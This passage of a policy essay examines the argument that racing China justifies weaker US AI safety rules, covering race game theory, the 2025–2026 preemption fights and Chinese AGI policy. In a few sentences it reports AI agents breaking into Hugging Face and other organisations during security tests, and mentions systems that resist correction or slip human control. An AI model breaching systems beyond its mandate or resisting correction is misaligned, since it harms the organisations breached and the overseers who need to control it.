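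Abiri's case has a weakness too, because a rule that binds only American developers cannot keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for long if Chinese open-weight models offer it within months. Such a rule does most good against dangers that arise first in the leading laboratories, such as losing control of a new system or having its weights stolen. Against biological weapons, it may help more to require DNA suppliers to screen orders, which Abiri also supports. Screening works whichever country's model a criminal has used, and it hardly slows AI developers.

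The choice can be reduced to a simple comparison. Suppose a rule lowers the American chance of finishing first by *p* percentage points and the chance of a disaster by *r* points. If a disaster would be *k* times as bad as finishing second, the rule is worth having when

*k* × *r* > *p*

With *k* at 2, a rule that lowers the chance of winning by two percentage points is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than one. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster sets *k* at 1, and the rule must then lower the risk by more than two points. No one can measure these quantities well, but a defender of the China argument has to claim that a rule's harm to the chance of winning outweighs the reduction in risk, not just that the rule costs some speed.

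### If AI speeds up AI research

The best reply to Abiri is that a lead of months could matter much more in future than it does now. If AI takes over AI research, as proponents of the race narrative assume, even a small lead could keep growing. In an early presentation to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

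Suppose, again with invented numbers, that research becomes ten times faster once a developer's AI reaches a certain level. An American developer that got there four months before its Chinese rival would do 40 months' worth of research at the old pace in that time. If safety tests had delayed it by two weeks, it would do 35 months' worth. If they had delayed it by six months, the Chinese developer would get there first and do 20 months' worth before the American one reached that level.

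The reply therefore restores the premise that a lead can last, and it greatly strengthens the case against a long delay by one country alone. It matters much less for a short delay, because a lead of 35 months' worth of research is still enormous.

The argument also depends on how fast AI research could become. Rendall and colleagues think that coding agents, AI programs that write and test software, may already be an early stage of this speed-up. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that purchasing, manufacturing and everyday adoption would still slow the spread of new ideas. A rival could also steal the leader's model weights and gain much of the same speed. By late 2026 no company had pulled far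 ahead of the others.

Rapid self-improvement would also make safety work more urgent, because people would have less time to notice and correct a mistake. Abiri thinks there might be no second chance with a system that resisted correction. This is why Aschenbrenner wanted a lead long enough to use part of it for safety work.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to show how a race can lead developers to take more risk than any of them would like. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability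 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is the *k* = 1 case in the earlier comparison.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ also equal to 1, and suppose neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same *s*, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε, and each extra win is worth *s*, so it gains ε × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and loss balance when

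*s* = 1/2

At that point neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, even though both teams would be better off if both took full precautions. With five teams instead of two, the chance rises to 80%.

Information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind does the same to stay in front. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ = 1:

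| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Halving the enmity between the teams reduces the danger in every case. The race is always safest when the teams know neither capability, but at the lower enmity, knowing both is safer than knowing only their own. The model gives a reason to worry about constant public reports on who is ahead and about describing a rival's victory as a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on joint limits. They also find that risk falls when skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

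The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out a great deal. In the model, all teams have the same enmity, know exactly how risky their choices are, and settle on a strategy at once instead of reacting to each other over time. There is only one race, with no copying, theft or smaller accidents that might serve as a warning.

In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant suggested adding a government regulator to the model of the race. The participant also argued that developers would need to take some precautions just to build a working system, which would weaken the model's assumption that precautions only slow a team down.

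The model supports joint limits more clearly than rules for one country. If the law made only one team take more precautions, that team's score would fall and a less careful rival would be more likely to win. The argument about China follows the same reasoning, but how much it matters depends on how much the precautions slow the team down.

### Other policies from the same premises

A person can accept all four premises and still want substantial regulation. If a lead is valuable, developers should have to protect their model weights from theft. The government also needs to know what the leading systems can do. Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, asked the White House in 2025 to give federal agencies "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system".

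The same premises also support chip controls, which slow China instead of the United States. In Strange Loop Canon's summary, Alexander estimated that the American advantage in computing power could range from 1.7 times to 30 times depending on export policy, a far larger effect than a 2% rise in training costs would have. He accused people of inconsistency if they opposed safety rules but supported selling chips to China. Sacks took both positions, though he could answer that chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

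Abiri finds a similar argument in China. President Xi Jinping told senior officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". When China's internet regulator completed its rules on generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. Reuters reported that the final rules were much less onerous because Beijing wanted to support the technology. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

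Abiri uses "mutually assured deregulation" to describe how each government can cite the other's ambitions as a reason to relax its own rules. He admits that the evidence from China is circumstantial, because officials there do not debate such choices in public. Beijing also relaxed its rules much less than the comparison might suggest. It kept its security assessments and its controls on political content, including the kind of review that had delayed Ernie Bot.

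## Where the China argument was used against safety rules, and what it won

In 2025 and 2026, the China argument was most effective with the White House, which already wanted fewer rules for AI. It was much less effective as a case for taking away states' power to write their own rules. Trump and his allies twice tried and failed to get Congress to block state AI laws.

### Trump's first orders and Vance's speech in Paris

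Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal it, so R1 was not the reason. A week after the revocation, David Sacks complained that the order had "hamstrung" American companies.

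On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan and told them to undo any of Biden's AI measures that obstructed that policy. The order does not mention China. It objects to barriers to innovation and to "ideological bias" in AI.

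On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He mainly criticised Europe. He warned that too much regulation could kill a young industry, and complained about the costs that European content and privacy laws imposed on American companies, according to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He also thought restrictions would protect established companies from new competitors.

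Vance alluded to China without naming it. He promised to stop "hostile foreign adversaries" from using AI for surveillance and censorship, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* that Vance also said safety concerns did not all "go out the window".

The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement but the United States did not. The signers included China but not Britain. The statement was not binding, so signing it would not have put the United States at a disadvantage in a race with China.

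### What the companies asked for in March 2025

The White House (2025) says it received more than 10,000 replies to its request for public comment on the coming Action Plan. Just Security compared the main replies and found common themes, including energy, export controls and federal preemption of state laws.

OpenAI (2025) tied preemption most closely to China. It counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year and argued that these could benefit China, because states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. It presented R1 as evidence that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

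OpenAI proposed that companies that chose to work with the federal government on testing and national security get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as those in SB 1047. In a footnote, it acknowledged that preempting state rules would require an act of Congress. OpenAI also cited China in its case on copyright, arguing that Chinese developers would train on protected books and articles whether or not American developers could.

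The point about enforcement has some merit, because a state cannot easily fine a Chinese developer that has no office there and gives its model away. But the number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on developers, since most state bills never become law and many of these had nothing to do with frontier models. OpenAI's alternative was also a weak safety measure, because participation was voluntary.

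Google also asked for preemption and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. Anthropic was at least as worried about China as OpenAI was, but focused on stronger government testing and tighter chip controls.

### The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called his hearing "Winning the AI Race". The witnesses were Sam Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and offered a choice between American freedom and European control. His model was a 1998 law that temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access. The law originally ran for three years and Congress later extended it, though Cruz called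 it a ten-year moratorium.

When Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require government approval before a company could release a model, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Goldman (2025) recalled in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that two years earlier Altman had asked Congress for a new federal agency to license and audit powerful models. A licence is a form of prior approval, so he had reversed his position.

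Altman explained his shift by saying he had learned more about how the world worked and had become more afraid of rules going too far. Competition from China probably contributed, and OpenAI's growth into a large business may have too. Goldman noted that nearly a fifth of OpenAI's staff now worked in sales, and that half of those working on long-term risks had left by the previous summer.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, replied that nobody on his side was proposing the European-style approval Cruz had attacked. No such proposal was before the committee. Schatz asked whether companies could regulate themselves, and Altman said no, adding that "some policy is good". Altman also told Senator Amy Klobuchar that he agreed with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Cruz had described California's SB 1047 as a registration scheme that had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the state's legislature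 had passed it and the governor had vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans, but not to wait for a licence.

The more serious complaint was about inconsistent state laws. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, said that the lead over China had shrunk to about six months and asked how a patchwork of state rules would affect that lead. Altman said it would be "quite bad", because OpenAI could hardly work out how to comply with 50 different sets of regulations. Neither he nor Lummis estimated how much time compliance would take, so it can't be compared with the six-month lead.

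The witnesses were more specific about other delays. Tim Sheehy, a Republican from Montana, asked each of them to name in five words or fewer what they most needed from the government. Smith asked for electricians and AI education, Intrator for easier construction of large projects, Altman for help with supply chains, and Su for policies to help companies "run faster". Smith said that a federal wetlands permit for a data centre took 18 to 24 months, compared with six to nine months for state and local permits. His figures suggest that the federal permit delayed Microsoft far more than any AI safety rule then in force.

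Altman also played down the DeepSeek shock, which had given the China argument much of its force. Asked how important DeepSeek was, he called it "not a huge deal", though he expected more good models from the company. Su and Smith thought it mattered somewhat more. Altman's answer was consistent with what OpenAI had written in March, since he still believed that the American lead was small, but it made R1 look less like a reason for emergency measures.

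Cruz ended by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but he said a single, light federal approach "sounds great to me". The other witnesses broadly agreed.

### The ten-year bar on state AI laws

Within days, House Republicans put such a bar into Trump's main tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except for laws that helped AI spread and general laws that treated AI like anything else. The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, but members were voting mainly on taxes and spending, so the result did not clearly show support for the bar. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican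 from Georgia, later said she had not known about the bar and would have voted against the bill if she had.

Preemption usually replaces state rules with national ones, but the bar came with no federal safety law, so it would have removed many state rules and put nothing in their place.

Senate Republicans planned to use a budget process that lets a bill pass with a simple majority but requires each provision to mainly concern federal money. Cruz therefore turned the bar on state AI laws into a condition for receiving broadband funds, so a state could keep its laws if it gave up the money. He later limited the condition to a new $500 million fund.

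Supporters relied heavily on the China argument. Cruz had already made it at his hearing, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick backed the bar as a way to keep America ahead. But many Republicans were not persuaded. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children online and the musicians in her state, which had passed a law in 2024 against AI copies of their voices. Josh Hawley of Missouri distrusted the technology companies and did not want to shield them from state law. Others objected in principle to Washington taking powers from the states.

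Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the bar. They supported the rest of Trump's bill but wanted to keep their power to protect their citizens. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had made a similar request in May. These opponents mostly did not deny that the United States was racing China, but they thought the race was a poor reason to give up laws against deepfakes, scams and harm to children.

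Dario Amodei, who shared Cruz's concern about China, also opposed the bar. In a New York Times article on 5 June, he called it too blunt, because AI was changing too fast for Congress to block state regulation for ten years. He wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish their safety policies and tests.

On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the bar to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses. But the exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so many of those laws could still have been open to challenge. Blackburn dropped the deal the next day and proposed removing the bar altogether. Cruz blamed opponents, and he counted China, Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader among them.

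Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he knew he would lose. The Democrats and their allies had 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans for a majority. Still, the China argument had failed to keep Republicans united, even though they controlled the Senate and the president badly wanted the bill.

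### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

On 3 June, while senators argued over the bar, Lutnick renamed the government's main body for testing advanced AI. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and look for security flaws and hidden foreign influence in rival countries' AI. It would also oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

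In March, OpenAI had proposed a very similar change, "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a single point of contact for companies and having it check foreign models for back doors. But the administration had disliked the institute's association with Biden from the start, so the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI caused the change.

China was also an argument for keeping a safety body. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but continued to test models, and its work on DeepSeek gave an administration suspicious of regulation a reason to value its staff. Like its predecessor, CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

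### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July under the title "Winning the Race". It recommended removing federal rules that hindered AI. It also revived a version of Cruz's funding proposal, telling agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funds. But it said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation.

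The plan also used the race to justify some safety work. It called for research on how AI models reach their answers and how to control them, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. The China argument helped keep binding rules out of the plan but did not remove safety from federal policy. Companies got much of what they had asked for in March, except preemption, which only Congress could give them.

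### A second attempt and an executive order

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Trump backed them on social media on 18 November, writing that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

Preemption failed again. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called it a subsidy to big technology companies, and Sanders and Hawley repeated their objections. By early December House leaders had given up on including it in the bill.

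Trump then acted alone. In the order of 11 December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He did not name China, and he also gave reasons unrelated to a race, such as the cost to start-ups, state interference with interstate trade, and a Colorado anti-discrimination law that he thought could make models give false answers.

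An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits and federal funding. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the most "onerous" of those laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme. He also asked two federal agencies to consider whether existing law or a new federal disclosure standard could override some state rules.

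Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. He told them it should not override otherwise lawful state rules on children's safety, data centre infrastructure or the states' own use of AI. The exemption for children's safety rules addressed one of the main objections to the ten-year bar. By then, the White House had evidently concluded that the China argument alone would not win over enough Republicans.

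### The state laws that passed anyway

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, three months after the Senate vote. He had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, but the new law consisted mainly of disclosure rules and had no shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted California to deem companies compliant if they had already accepted federal or European commitments. Little in the law could delay a new model, so opponents had a harder time arguing that it would help China.

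In November 2025, the political fund Leading the Future announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. The fund, whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that state laws like his would slow American progress and help China win.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, the same month as Trump's order, after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The companies therefore won some concessions. Concern about China may have played a part, but Hochul also wanted New York's rules to match California's, which would answer the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI bill, SB 315.

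Trump's order and the threat of lawsuits did not stop the largest states from acting. California's and New York's laws were similar, which weakened the claim that companies would face 50 incompatible systems, at least for frontier safety. The claim remained stronger for other uses of AI, such as hiring and insurance, where state laws differed more.

### Companies ask for national rules

By September 2026 the companies had changed their public position. In July OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed.

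This went further than the voluntary partnership OpenAI had proposed in March 2025. The company had wanted federal rather than state regulation since 2024, and national rules could still give it the preemption it wanted, so this was not a complete reversal. But opponents of safety rules could no longer easily claim to speak for the developers they said they were protecting.

Trump was not persuaded. CBS News reported that he said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The six companies promised to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the work, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord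 to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. It resembles OpenAI's 2025 proposal for voluntary cooperation in place of state rules, except that the companies got no preemption in return. The accord goes further than Trump had wanted at the start of his term, and the summer's security failures explain that better than any change in his view of China. His refusal to go further still suggests that the race narrative continued to influence him.

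### The FRONTIER Act and the November elections

Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act, the main proposal in Congress for national rules. After the November elections, Trahan began to rework it and was considering going ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so California could keep stricter rules, close to the opposite of what Cruz had wanted. The new version would also require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

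The Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so more states may now pass AI laws. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two issues, that share may include voters who were angry about electricity bills but had no opinion on safety tests.

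Even a new majority might not produce a new law, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to join them. A new AI safety caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, is one sign of possible support. Its members want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, so China is likely to remain part of the debate even among supporters of regulation.

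The ratings in the table are judgements, based on when people raised the argument, who needed persuading and what other reasons they had.

| Contest | Outcome | Weight of the China argument |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's safety order, January 2025 | Trump revoked it | Little; Republicans had promised this before R1 |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | The United States did not sign | Some; Vance was mainly attacking European rules |
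| US AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | Renamed CAISI; testing continued | Some; it also gave the body a reason to survive |
| Ten-year bar on state laws, May to July 2025 | House passed it; Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Considerable among supporters, but not enough to win |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Fewer federal rules, some safety research | Considerable, with an administration that already agreed |
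| Preemption in the defence bill, late 2025 | Leaders dropped it | Central to Trump's case, but not enough to win |
| Executive order on state laws, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding threats; no automatic repeal | Considerable, alongside cost and political bias |
| SB 53, RAISE and Illinois SB 315 | All passed; New York softened its law | Little on passage; perhaps some on RAISE's final terms |
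| National safety rules, September 2026 | Voluntary accord | Some with Trump, less with the companies |
| FRONTIER Act, after the November 2026 elections | Undecided | Not yet clear |

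## Whether China is racing for the same goal

The China argument rests on the premise that China is trying to build the same thing as the leading American laboratories. Abiri accepted this for the sake of argument, and many American politicians treat it as obvious. Whether it is true depends on what the goal of the race is taken to be.

"Racing" can mean at least four things. Companies may compete for customers. Armed forces may want better weapons than their rivals have. Developers may try to keep up with the best models, whoever makes them. Or a government or company may try to reach AGI or superintelligence first, expecting a lasting advantage. The China argument depends on this last kind of race, because it treats finishing second as a permanent loss. An article in Lawfare objects that competition in military AI, unlike a race, has no finish line.

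### Customers, weapons and the frontier

Competition for customers is the easiest kind to show. Chinese developers have won users around the world with cheap open-weight models, and the State Council set turnover targets for the industry as early as 2017.

The Chinese military also wants AI. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and its suppliers, a count that Reuters could not verify. But an army can use existing models to improve its drones or sort intelligence without expecting superintelligence, and the Pentagon buys AI for similar purposes.

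Chinese developers are also close to the frontier, three to nine months behind by recent estimates. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls them "doggedly in pursuit" and predicts that they will be well placed to follow if an American laboratory achieves superintelligence. Following costs less than leading and makes commercial sense even for a company that expects no decisive moment. But a close follower could reach superintelligence within months of the leader, so Americans cannot count on a long lead even though Beijing is not trying to be first.

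### The case that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against the race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He argues that China is not acting on the idea that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely, though he finds the idea itself plausible in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues. He does not deny that the two countries compete.

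In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke set out the evidence from Chinese policy. Most influential advisers in Beijing doubted that AGI was close, and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. When Zhipu and DeepSeek produced models close to Western ones in 2024, the government had a good reason to start a national AGI project, but it promoted the use of AI across the economy instead.

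American companies have had reasons to exaggerate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was a sales pitch. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, so it is not independent support for his thesis, but it quotes several China specialists who reach similar conclusions.

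American companies may be right about what China wants even if their claims serve their own interests. Not all American officials believe in a race to AGI, however. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. By that definition, Washington and Beijing have much the same goal of getting other countries to use their products, and neither has to reach superintelligence first. Trump's language has been closer to the idea of a race to AGI. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a line quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

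### What Chinese policy asks for

China's top leaders discussed AI at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. Xi Jinping told them to face up to the gaps with other countries and redouble their efforts. He wanted the state to concentrate resources on advanced chips and basic software, so that China could run AI on systems it controlled. He also called for a strong focus on applications and warned of unprecedented risks. Xi appeared to want China to catch up and stop depending on foreign suppliers, but he did not set a goal of building superintelligence first.

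In August 2025 the State Council issued a more specific plan, "AI Plus", which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The plan resembles "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to spread internet services through other industries, and its most urgent concerns are economic growth and an ageing population.

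The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI, saying in Transformer's translation that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is a weak commitment compared with the numerical targets in AI Plus, but it shows that Beijing wants to keep open the option of pursuing AGI. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that overtakes humanity. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has likewise compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

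Xi has also worried about overinvestment. In July 2025 he asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He probably would not have grouped AI with electric vehicles if he believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, though he might still have objected to waste.

China could have a secret AGI programme that its public plans don't mention, but a large one would be hard to hide because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Transformer reported no concerted move to bring China's computing power under central control, a step it considered necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI.

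Spending is a less reliable guide to intent. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a Chinese company that badly wanted to reach AGI first might spend just as little, because it has less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks spreading AI through industry simply suits China's strengths, including its factories, industrial data and large supply of mid-level engineers.

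State support for AI is large but spread widely. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry, along with official advice to AI leaders about travelling abroad. The money suggests that Beijing considers AI strategically important, but a loan programme for a whole industry, from chips to robots, is poorly suited to funding one decisive project.

### What the founders want

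The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng described AGI as DeepSeek's goal well before R1, and the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want to build it. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025, and that September he described superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

These statements are some evidence that the companies want to build AGI. DeepSeek hired researchers to work on general methods when it had few products to sell, as one would expect if it meant what it said. But a grand aim also attracts engineers and investors, and Alibaba has a commercial reason to promote AI because it sells the cloud services that developers need. A company can also want to build AGI without believing it must do so before the Americans. DeepSeek publishes its methods and weights, which would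 be an odd strategy if it expected a short lead to bring lasting control.

Chinese researchers disagree about what AGI is and how to reach it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models ever larger will produce AGI. He and Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If the government listened mainly to them, it would put more money into robots than into huge data centres like those American developers are building.

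Some analysts think the race is real. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, predicts that the race between the superpowers will intensify as AGI comes closer. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society accepts that the competition and its risks are real but questions whether it is a decisive race to AGI.

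Part of the disagreement is about timing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that China was "not presently racing". Aschenbrenner warned that Beijing would recognize the importance of AGI later, which China's 2025 policies could not disprove. The Chinese government can move very quickly once it settles on a priority, and Chinese companies already have the engineers an AGI project would need.

### Chinese statements on superintelligence in late 2026

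By late 2026 the discussion had spread beyond companies to *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), surveys this and other recent Chinese statements. On 16 November *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the danger to human survival in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and the article did not call for slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

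Chinese developers were also discussing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the concept "a very plain idea". This weakens the claim that only Americans take recursive self-improvement seriously. jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies had begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an exception. A company could also automate its research just to save money, but if the method worked well enough, the company might end up in the race anyway.

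Officials and their advisers mostly continued to stress development under human control. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is the main thing" and that fears should not lead to limits on AI as such. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their designed limits or change their own goals. His remarks appear in sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, so the quotation is a translation of a translation.

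When the Trump administration began to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China "respects the U.S. formulation" but kept using the term "artificial intelligence" (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should keep AI "under human control" (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Another ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, stressed every country's right to develop its own AI and use it to solve practical problems (Kurir, *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*). Diplomats have good reason to sound cooperative, so these statements are weaker evidence than budgets and plans.

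### How belief in a race can create one

The belief that China is racing could become true even if it is mistaken now. If American leaders act on it by cutting off chips and promising to win, Chinese leaders may conclude that AI matters more than they thought and that they must not fall behind. Their response would then seem to confirm the original belief.

A simple game shows when this can happen. Suppose each country can race or hold back, and values the results as follows. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

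| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but a country that expects its rival to race should race too. Let *q* be the probability that the rival races. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 3 − *q*. Holding back is better only when

4 − 4*q* > 3 − *q*, so *q* < 1/3

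An American government that saw a 20% chance that China was racing would hold back, while one that saw a 50% chance would race. If that convinced Beijing to race too, both countries would get a payoff of 2 instead of 4, although neither had wanted a race.

The result changes if a country that races while its rival holds back wins decisively. If the value of that outcome rises from 3 to 5, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Reassurance would then fail, and the two countries would need an agreement they could enforce. AI Impacts, a research group, makes a related distinction between many people building AI very fast and speed being the best selfish move. People often treat the fact that many are building fast as proof that doing so is in their interest.

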